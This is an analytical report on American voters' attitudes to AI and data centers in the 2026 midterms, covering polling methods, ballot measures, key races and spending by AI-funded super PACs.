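Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing. The P-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

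| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
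| Their impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The one clearly significant result goes against them, since people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm as well. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

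Polls outside the laboratory fit this. The share of Democrats who were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to two-thirds in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In October, 84% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened American workers. These concerns didn't disappear, though they might have grown even more without the warnings.

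The objection is stronger for institutions, because their time is limited. A Senate committee that spends its few hearing days on loss of control can't spend them on children's use of chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effect on funding and regulators' attention an open question.

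Another version of the objection is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success could have produced both the investment and the fear. It concedes that executives could distract from present harms if they resist regulation while promoting self-regulation. Counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after major warnings would test these claims better than more surveys.

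Campaigners may be able to combine the two subjects. In Engagious' focus groups, the narrative that worked best with both liberals and conservatives started with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to Hugging Face and catastrophe.

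## How high does AI rank among voters' priorities?

AI ranked near the bottom of voters' priorities in 2026 when pollsters made them choose one issue. When voters rated each issue separately, most said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their vote. Commentators used the first result to play down the backlash and the second to call the midterms a data center election. The results measure salience in different ways, so both can be true. But neither shows how many voters had catastrophic risk in mind.

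There are four main ways to measure salience:

- An open question asks people to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words. It shows what is on their minds before a pollster suggests anything, but it can miss problems they care about that don't come to mind first.
- A choice from a list asks people which issue matters most. It shows which issues win when they compete, but not how close the losers came, and nobody can choose an issue that the pollster left out.
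- A rating asks how important each issue is, one at a time. It shows how many people care about an issue, but not which issue they would put first.
- A candidate-choice experiment asks people to choose between imaginary candidates who differ in several ways at once. It shows how much support a position on AI wins or loses when voters also have to weigh other things.

### Picking one issue

Few voters chose AI when they had to pick their top issues. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% named AI as their top issue, compared with 29% for the cost of living. With second choices included, the figures were 4% and 46%.

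An NBC News poll in October found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports the same figure from TrueDot's late October survey of 1,952 registered voters, in which data centers ranked 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and might have welcomed a low number, but NBC had no such interest.

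AI came last in a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote," Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said at a Newsweek webinar on 10 November. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), which reports the result, gives neither the question's wording nor the sample size, so the 1% is only a rough figure, but it is close to what the other pollsters found.

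These lists may understate concern about data centers because the issues on them overlap. Reason argues that voters object to data centers mainly because they fear higher electricity prices, so some of that anger shows up under the cost of living. This is plausible, since 76% of Texas voters in a University of Houston poll cited by Lundry expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. But a voter who picks the cost of living for this reason wants lower bills, and a law on testing frontier models wouldn't lower them.

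AI would probably rank even lower if pollsters asked an open-ended question. Voters would have to think of AI without a prompt, and pollsters would count an answer like "my electric bill" as a concern about prices, even if the voter blamed AI for it.

### Rating each issue

The Voter Poll asked how much various issues had mattered to people's votes for Congress. For AI and data centers, 23% answered "crucial" and 33% "a major factor". The table gives the combined share for each issue, based on NBC figures that Lundry reports.

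| Issue | Crucial or major factor (%) |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90 |
| Cost of living | 89 |
| War in Iran | 74 |
| Immigration enforcement | 73 |
| AI and data centers | 56 |

Several news organisations published results from this one survey, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. SSRS (2026) lists the partners as ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, MS Now, NBC and the Associated Press. They also write the questionnaire together, according to the methods statement for the previous year's poll (SSRS, 2025). NBC's figure of 23% for "crucial" and the AP's figure of about one in four are therefore roundings of the same result. Lundry writes that CBS's exit poll "also landed at 76%" for opposition to a local data center, the same as NBC's, but both figures come from the same survey.

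According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), the survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so the national figures have little random sampling error. But if a question was misleading, or certain kinds of voters refused to take part, every partner published the same error.

Voters often rate issues as important when they can do so for as many as they like. In a May survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News (2026), 26% called candidates' views on data centers very important to their vote and another 45% called them somewhat important. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that clear majorities of both parties' voters rated the future of democracy as very important, even though the economy came first. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, also found that Democrats rated most issues as more important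 than Republicans did, so a party gap in ratings of AI may have little to do with AI.

TrueDot tested how much the form of the question inflates the answer by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in the second half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

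Since TrueDot divided the voters at random, the 24-point gap almost certainly comes from the wording. A question that starts with "how much" implies some influence, and many people seem to accept that. If the Voter Poll's ratings were inflated in the same proportion, the corrected figure would be about 32% rather than 56% (56 × 33/57). The true figure could be higher, because TrueDot asked about candidates' positions, and even a voter who cares deeply about data centers has no reason to be influenced if both candidates oppose them.

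### How 560 voters become 10

The Voter Poll's 56% and Cygnal's 1% seem impossible to reconcile, but simple arithmetic shows how both could be right.

In the Voter Poll, 23% of respondents rated AI and data centers "crucial" and 33% rated them "a major factor", for a combined 56%. The combined share was 90% for corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. On average, respondents gave one of these two ratings to nearly four of the five issues.

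At least 450 of the 560 voters who rated AI highly must also have rated the cost of living highly, because only 110 of the 1,000 voters did not.

Now suppose a pollster asks the same people for the one issue that drove their vote. They have only 1,000 answers to give this time, instead of 3,820 high ratings. If 10 of them name AI, in line with Cygnal's 1%, then at least 550 of the 560 have chosen an issue that mattered more to them. Nobody has to change their mind or mislead the pollster. (The real polls interviewed different people, but that doesn't affect the logic.)

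A candidate who wants to know how many voters might take some notice of her position on AI should use the 560, discounted for TrueDot's result. The 10 is a much better guide to how many would vote on AI alone.

In the Voter Poll, the two methods produced different orders. Corruption had the highest rating, but when voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Voters who cared about corruption may have chosen "democracy", or corruption may not have been on the list.

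### AI or data centers?

The Voter Poll doesn't show how many of the 560 were worried about AI itself. Someone who fears superintelligence and someone kept awake by a data centre's cooling system might both have answered "crucial". The news organisations also described the item differently. NBC called it "AI and data centers", while CBS News called it "AI data centers", which covers only the facilities.

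Opinion about data centers can change without a change in opinion about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) describes a survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July. Opposition to a nearby data center had risen 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years was statistically unchanged at 39%. A combined question could therefore show growing concern about "AI and data centers" even if nobody had become more worried about AI.

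The two attitudes are still related. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Jim Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas, says in CBS News' *New polling on data centers shows how the issue could impact* that the data center issue draws on discomfort with AI and hostility to large companies, as well as on the centers' effects on their neighbours. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the Newsweek webinar that the voters he heard felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one specific thing.

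When people explain why they dislike data centers, only a minority mention AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 1,000 adults answered in their own words. The environment came up most often, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI and its industry at 13% and utility costs at 10%. In TrueDot's survey, the top worry about data centers was higher electricity bills at 23%, followed by AI harms and strain on the grid, both at 15%, and water use at 13%.

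The surveys differ on electricity bills, but both suggest that about one person in seven has AI itself in mind. Not all of these people fear a catastrophe, since "AI harms" could just as easily mean lost jobs. People who worry about AI but have no opinion on data centers may also have chosen the Voter Poll's item, so one in seven isn't an estimate for the 560.

Future polls could avoid this problem by asking a random half of voters about data centers and the other half about the danger of losing control of advanced AI.

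### Choosing between candidates

Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll came closer to covering frontier AI. Nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The station concluded that AI could play a major role in the midterms.

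That conclusion goes too far, because the question described only one of the candidate's positions. A lifelong Republican can honestly say he prefers candidates who support guardrails and still never vote for a Democrat who promises them.

A candidate-choice experiment deals with this problem. Researchers show each person two imaginary candidates with randomly chosen parties and positions. One might be a Democrat who would cap electricity prices and require safety tests for AI, and the other a Republican who would cut taxes and leave AI alone. Over thousands of such pairs, candidates who support safety tests resemble those who oppose them in every other respect, on average. Any difference in how often people choose the two kinds of candidate must therefore come from their positions on AI.

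Suppose that candidates who support safety tests win 53% of the time and those who oppose them win 47%. The position is then worth 6 points. If belonging to the voter's own party is worth 40 points in the same experiment, a candidate's position on AI would rarely outweigh party, and would matter mostly to voters with weak loyalties. (These numbers are invented.)

An experiment like this would be the best test of whether fear of frontier AI can win votes, since it could vary positions on safety tests and data centers separately. But it may overstate the effect, because every participant has to read the candidates' positions on AI, while many voters in a real election never learn them.

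### Has AI become more important to voters?

AI mattered very little to voters in early 2025, but it has become more important to them since then. Reason describes data centers as having been "a practical non-issue" as recently as 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the first signs of a backlash in the November 2025 elections, when anger about data centers and household electricity bills helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey.

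Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) offered voters 15 issues, and AI was not among them. The firm had added AI by June, which suggests that it had begun to think the issue mattered. Without a February figure, nobody can say whether June's 1% was a rise.

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) gives better evidence of growth. In March the firm ranked 40 issues with a "maxdiff" experiment, in which people see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important. Combining many such choices gives a full ranking, including issues that almost nobody would put first. AI came 30th, but it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. (An issue that starts near the bottom has more room to rise.)

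It's unclear whether AI kept rising after that. Later polls put AI at 1% in June and November, and data centers at 3% twice in October. The difference may come entirely from which option each poll listed.

The warnings of September 2026 didn't move AI into the top group of issues. The Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that voters of both parties held those priorities in October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that respondents to an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

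Voters' priorities can change quickly when something affects them directly. In Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025), the share whose top concern was inflation and the economy rose from 17% to 23% in one month, while the share most concerned about threats to democracy fell from 21% to 14%. Concern about AI could rise as fast after an incident that hurt many people.

### Can a low-ranked issue still matter?

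A small group of voters can decide a close race if they care enough about one issue to switch sides. Suppose 3% of voters care about data centers above everything else, and a third of them switch from one party's candidate to the other's. That is 1% of all voters, and because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, the margin changes by 2 points. Other voters could cancel this out by switching in the opposite direction, but few people seem to want a data center badly enough to base their vote on it.

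Primaries, in which a party chooses its candidate, can make an intense minority more powerful because far fewer people vote in them than in general elections. If 30 of 1,000 eligible voters care most about data centers, they make up 3% of eligible voters. If all 30 vote in a primary where only 200 people turn out, they make up 15% of those voting.

Activists can also put pressure on politicians between elections. According to a tracking website cited in Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026), at least 268 local groups in 37 states oppose data centers and are organising more than 300,000 people. That is about 0.1% of American adults, but a few dozen of them can fill a council meeting. Some politicians have changed their minds. One candidate for governor of Alabama called fears about data centers "bullcrap" in July and was campaigning for strict rules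 by October. Mamo observed that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania also became more skeptical as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, but admitted that he hadn't seen their internal polling.

Intense minorities probably have much less influence over frontier AI regulation than over data centers. A data center's neighbours can meet, attend planning hearings and vote out the officials who approved it. People who fear superintelligence live all over the country, and their local councils can do almost nothing about it. Many of the most committed are researchers in a few cities, where they are unlikely to swing a close race.

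Voters may want politicians to act on AI even if it doesn't decide their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills. In TrueDot's survey, 10% picked data centers as a priority for Washington in 2027, compared with 38% for the economy. A legislator therefore runs little risk with voters whether she supports regulation or ignores it, so she may worry more about a company that could pay for her opponent's advertisements.

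## Did concern about AI change the 2026 election results?

Concern about AI probably did not decide which party controls Congress, because Democrats won easily and voters had many other reasons to choose them. It may have widened the Democrats' lead, especially in states like Texas and Ohio, where candidates fought over data centers.

According to Reuters' count, relayed in Huber's *November Midterms Breakdown*, by 1 December Democrats had won 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three races uncalled, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They had gained 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. To change who controls the House, concern about AI would have had to decide at least 42 of the races Democrats won. To change who controls the Senate, it would have had to decide at least six, since a Republican vice president breaks ties.

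### Prices, Trump, corruption and Iran

The economy is the most obvious explanation. CBS News (2026) reports from its exit polls that, for the second election in a row, most voters said inflation had caused them hardship. Those who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, though the same discontent had helped Trump in 2024. About two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and Huber reports that about eight in ten of those voters backed Democrats. So roughly 53% of all voters blamed Trump for the economy and voted Democratic.

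Trump was unpopular, with 32% approval in Reuters/Ipsos polling. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, which uses final Voter Poll data, reports that 98% of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate disapproved of him. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that about six in ten voters under 30 gave opposition to Trump as one reason for their House vote, compared with about four in ten of those 45 and over.

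Among Democratic House voters, 62% said government corruption was crucial to their vote, 59% said the cost of living was, and fewer than 30% said AI data centers were. Of the same voters, 95% thought the United States had been wrong to take military action in Iran, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses. The war and the cost of living overlap as explanations, because a war in an oil-producing region can raise fuel prices.

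The swing was also broad. Compared with 2024, 94% of counties moved towards Democrats, and no state moved towards Republicans. Local fights over data centers can't explain a shift in places that had none. General anxiety about AI could, since it exists everywhere, but so could high prices and an unpopular president. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, said calling it an AI election was "wish-casting" and that the election was a referendum on Trump and his economy.

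### Did AI add 8 points to the Democrats' lead?

In the Voter Poll, the 23% of voters who called AI and data centers crucial backed Democratic House candidates by 66% to 31%. Multiplying that 35-point gap by 23% gives about 8 points, which looks like a large contribution to the Democratic victory.

The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't measure how much concern about AI changed the vote. Of every 1,000 voters, 230 called AI and data centers crucial. About 152 of them voted Democratic and 71 Republican, giving Democrats a lead of 81 votes, or 8 points of the national margin. But many of the 152 would have voted Democratic even if nobody had mentioned AI.

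AI could account for the whole 8 points only if the 230 would have split evenly without the issue. That would mean about 40 of the 152 Democratic voters, more than a quarter, would otherwise have voted Republican. This is hard to believe, since 93% of Democratic House voters strongly disapproved of Trump. If concern about AI led only five of the 152 to switch from the Republicans, it added 1 point to the national margin.

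The same method would be misleading for immigration, because many people who call that issue crucial are loyal Republicans, just as many who call AI crucial are loyal Democrats. Only 28% of Democratic House voters called immigration enforcement crucial, compared with nearly half of Republican ones, so multiplying would suggest that the issue cost Democrats several points.

The effect could still be larger than the 8 points, because AI may also have swayed some of the 33% who called it a major factor, or brought out voters who would otherwise have stayed home. An experiment on candidate choice, or interviews with the same voters before and after the campaign, could help show how many votes the issue changed.

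Opposition to data centers was also too common to divide voters cleanly by party. In the Voter Poll, 76% of all voters opposed having one in their community, including 88% of people who voted for Democratic House candidates. If Democrats won between 52% and 56% of the House vote, about six in ten of the remaining voters must have opposed one too.

### A link that survived the controls

The August survey of 1,000 adults that Talking Points Memo republished from The Conversation also covered how people planned to vote. Of respondents, 65% opposed data centers in their community, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Opponents favored the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and in states with a Senate election they favored the Democratic Senate candidate by 47% to 28%.

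Part of this lead reflects party affiliation. If the sample had contained equal numbers of Democrats, independents and Republicans, Democrats would have made up 39% of the opponents and Republicans 27%. If all Democrats and Republicans had voted for their own party and independents had split evenly, this difference alone would have put Democratic candidates 12 points ahead among opponents.

The researchers therefore adjusted for partisanship, ideology and demographics, and opponents of data centers were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic. This is better evidence than the 66–31 split because it compares people with similar politics and backgrounds. But the article doesn't give the size of the adjusted link, so it could be small.

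A single survey cannot show whether voters turned to Democrats because they disliked data centers, or whether Democrats learned to dislike data centers from their party. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* supports the second possibility. It reports that hostility had grown faster among Democrats, and that 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump's voters.

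Opinions of Trump could also explain both answers. He promoted data centers, and before the election he said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one. Two independents with the same ideology might disagree about Trump, and the one who disliked him might reject both his candidates and the data centers he promoted. Adjusting for party and ideology wouldn't fully account for that difference.

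The survey also recorded voting intentions in August, and some respondents presumably didn't vote. The survey report says only that Republicans' connections with the AI industry "may have contributed to their poor showing".

### The local ballot measures

Voters could reject a data center through local ballot measures without choosing a party. The side that opposed or wanted to limit data centers won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November, according to a count by Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

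| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers completely | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some data centers, such as large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for large developments | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
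| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezone land for industrial use | 4 | Defeated |
| Allow data centers on a particular site | 1 | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Require stricter review of large developments | 1 | Defeated |

Talking Points Memo wrongly describes all 40 measures as limits that voters approved. In 13 of them, voters rejected a proposal that favored data centers. Some of those no votes may have come from people who were unsure about the measure and wanted to keep things as they were. That can't explain the other 27 results, where opponents of data centers had to vote yes.

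The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews by 325 to 105. The city council had already rezoned 320 acres for a data center that the measure would not have affected. The mayor disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers, since the proposed reviews also covered other large projects (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

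Other trackers gave different totals. Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) cites a tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting that counted 44 measures shortly before the election. It lists eight Maine towns with measures, while Ballotpedia's breakdown includes only four measures in the state. Maine doesn't report results for local questions, so trackers must get them from each town.

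Tallies also depend on which measures a tracker includes. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure if the ballot question itself is about data centers, so whether one like Harwood's belongs is debatable. Early reports also differ because officials were still counting votes. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) used Redbud's tracker to report at least 33 wins for opponents.

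Limits on data centers won in 40 of 41 contests, but this doesn't show what share of Americans oppose data centers, because places usually vote on them after a developer has proposed one or residents have organized against it. Ohio also accounted for 21 of the 41 measures. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters favored limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided from January to 13 November.

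The pattern weakened slightly on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). It then held in 46 of 49 measures, counting the city's two separately. But construction had already started, and the vote was about financing, so the result is weak evidence of whether residents would have invited the data center in the first place.

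The local results don't show that data centers helped Democrats. At the Newsweek webinar that Mills reports on, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that Democrats and Republicans had voted similarly on data center restrictions in the areas that passed them. A Republican in one of these areas could vote against data centers and for a Republican senator on the same ballot.

### Texas, Georgia and Ohio

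If concern about AI decided any major race, it was probably the one for governor of Texas. Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative, beat Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, and became the first Democrat to win the office since 1990. She had promised an immediate moratorium on new data center approvals. Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, reports that the moratorium was to last until the legislature met in January to pass protections for residents.

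Hinojosa's reasons had little to do with frontier risk. She complained that data centers were "guzzling up all our water, guzzling up all our electricity" while people had no say. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she also wanted companies to hire skilled union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements.

Abbott, who said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", had also turned against the industry. On 3 August, weeks after Hinojosa first called for a moratorium, he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's electric grid and ordered an audit of planned projects. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* notes that some of his measures were due to expire soon. Hinojosa called the halt a pause "in name only", and the group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing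 some permits.

Voters who wanted limits on data centers could find some in either campaign, which makes it harder to know how many votes the issue moved. In October, 79% of likely Texas voters supported limits on the number of data centers. Some rural voters may have switched away from Abbott. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, said polls showed discontent among rural voters, many of whom had reliably supported Abbott before.

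But the race also involved many other issues. IBTimes UK's *Gina Hinojosa Ends 31 Years of Republican Control in Texas* (2026) reports that education funding was one of Hinojosa's main issues. She also campaigned on household costs. Abbott's advertisements attacked her past support for transgender athletes, and she replied that he could call her "too woke" while she talked about working people who were "too broke". She courted Latino voters, about a third of the electorate, who swung towards Democrats across the country.

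Hinojosa was not the only Democrat to benefit in Texas, where the party also won an open Senate seat and the state House. Abbott's late change of position may have hurt him. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better by restricting data centers earlier, but that the margin was so large he would probably still have lost.

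Comparing Hinojosa's results with those of James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate seat, could help show whether her promise won votes that other Democrats could not. If it did, she should have done better relative to him near planned data centers than in the rest of Texas.

There is less reason to expect a large effect on the race for governor in Georgia. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports that opposition there had risen 5 points since December but stood at 47%, well below the 65% in a Fox News poll of Ohio. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) describes Republicans and Democrats attacking data centers in advertisements "from Georgia to Iowa". When both parties attack data centers, voters have less reason to choose between them on that issue. Prices also mattered. Among Georgians who elected a Democratic senator, economic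 concerns came ahead of the state of democracy, according to Scripps News.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers" for helping to attract projects and secure tax breaks. Brown was attacking Husted's record, which Husted could not change the way Abbott had changed his policy. The Republican Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". That warning is more persuasive than the League of Conservation Voters' claim that the issue propelled Brown to victory, because the committee had no reason to support environmental campaigners.

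Even so, the warning shows only that party strategists feared the issue. Other factors could explain the result. Brown was a well-known former senator, young voters in Ohio swung towards Democrats, and Republicans also lost Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina. Ohio's many ballot measures on data centers offer a possible test. If the issue hurt Husted, he should have lost more ground in towns that had a measure than in similar towns that did not, unless the measures let people protest against data centers and still vote for him.

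### Was a vote against data centers a vote about frontier risk?

Most people's concern was probably not about frontier risk. The environment was the most common reason people gave in The Conversation's survey, and only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or its industry. One person feared draining the region's water reserves, and another said local water and electricity prices had more than doubled. The answers about distrust come closest to frontier risk. One respondent wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". An insider might have said the same, but the respondent could equally have meant unreliable chatbots.

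The ballot measures reflect the same priorities. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that many of them applied only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of electricity, or for a limited time. A limit on electricity makes sense if people worry about bills and the grid, but it would do little for someone who fears superintelligence, since the company could train the same model in another town.

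Some opponents would object to almost any large development. In WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026), Joel Specht, who organized a measure in Conneaut, Ohio, said he and others weren't interested in anything built on usable farmland. An industry representative said that not every data center supports AI, although AI is the main reason companies are building new ones.

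Others think data centers have become a symbol of broader concerns. Steinhauser said that they represent fear of "being replaced by AI", as well as anger about energy prices and the power of technology companies. Persily argued that wider anxieties influenced how people saw data centers, and that AI executives had reinforced those anxieties by warning about job losses and other risks. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some participants apparently wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance.

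This view is plausible, because data centers are one of the few parts of the AI industry that voters can see and their towns can reject. But the wider fears in these accounts are mostly about jobs, privacy and who holds power, which could make voters more open to regulating AI in general without making loss of control a priority. Steinhauser's organization also campaigns for AI safety, so he has a reason to find support for his cause in the results.

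After the election, several data center developers backed a pledge to pay for their own power, use little water and be transparent with communities. The pledge could help separate local complaints from wider fears. If opposition collapses where developers keep these promises, people were mainly worried about bills and water, but if it persists, pollsters could ask whether the remaining worry is AI.

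Votes against data centers could still affect frontier AI, whatever the voters' motives. Companies plan to put about a quarter of their new US AI infrastructure in Texas, according to CNN figures cited by Bickerton. A long moratorium on data centers there could slow AI companies by limiting their computing power. Brad Carson, who leads a nonprofit that wants stronger AI safety rules, called Hinojosa's win "truly earth-shaking" for AI because so much of the construction is in Texas.

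### Neither party has won voters' trust on AI

Democrats seem to have an advantage on data centers. An exit poll by Hart Research gave them a 21-point lead over Republicans on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, an environmental group that wanted candidates to campaign on data centers, cited the poll.

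But Democrats can lead Republicans on an issue even when many voters trust neither party. For example, they would lead by 21 points if 40% of voters preferred Democrats, 19% preferred Republicans and 41% chose neither. In the Voter Poll, roughly half of the people who voted for a Democratic House candidate thought neither party could handle AI better, according to Scripps News. Of these voters, 65% believed AI would mostly hurt society.

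These voters backed Democrats despite their distrust on AI. Huber cites an Associated Press finding that people who thought neither party was better on the economy, health care or other issues also generally voted for Democrats. About two in ten people who backed Democratic candidates viewed the party unfavorably.

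## Who spent money on AI in the elections, and did it work?

Two rival networks, both funded mainly by people who work or invest in AI, spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override stricter state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. There appears to be no published estimate of how many votes the spending changed. Leading the Future's main target lost his race and most of the candidates it supported won, but many of those winners would probably have won anyway.

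### Where the money came from

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money largely because of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*. They must stay independent of the candidates they support, so a super PAC can buy an advertisement praising a candidate but can't plan it with the campaign. They must also disclose to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) their donors and which candidates they spent money for or against.

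Some nonprofits can pay for political advertising without naming their donors. If one of them gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists only the nonprofit's name. The Nation's *“Gray Money” Is Fueling a Bipartisan Arms Race for Control of Congress* (2026) traces at least $642 million that reached political committees this way by late August.

Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties. A main committee collects money and passes it to Think Big, which handles Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which handles Republicans. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks FEC filings, found that the three committees had raised $75.8 million by July 2026. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $50 million from the venture capitalists Marc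 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which together seem to account for almost all of the total.

The network itself claimed a higher figure in April, saying it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes the $140 million as "committed", so the network may not have received all of it yet. Brockman later backed out of giving a second $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

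Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Their network includes a super PAC for each party (Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values) and a nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

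Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Many expected the first gift to pay for election advertisements, but Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had ruled this out for federal races. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's educational work, more of the other donors' money is free for elections. By June, the nonprofit had taken $30 million from undisclosed sources. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

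Other groups announced large sums but were slow to spend them. In June, Meta had $65 million in two dormant committees and had spent only $1.9 million through its political committees, mostly on state races in Texas and Illinois. Innovation Council, a group allied with Trump, planned to spend $100 million, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that the group had missed the main primary battles.

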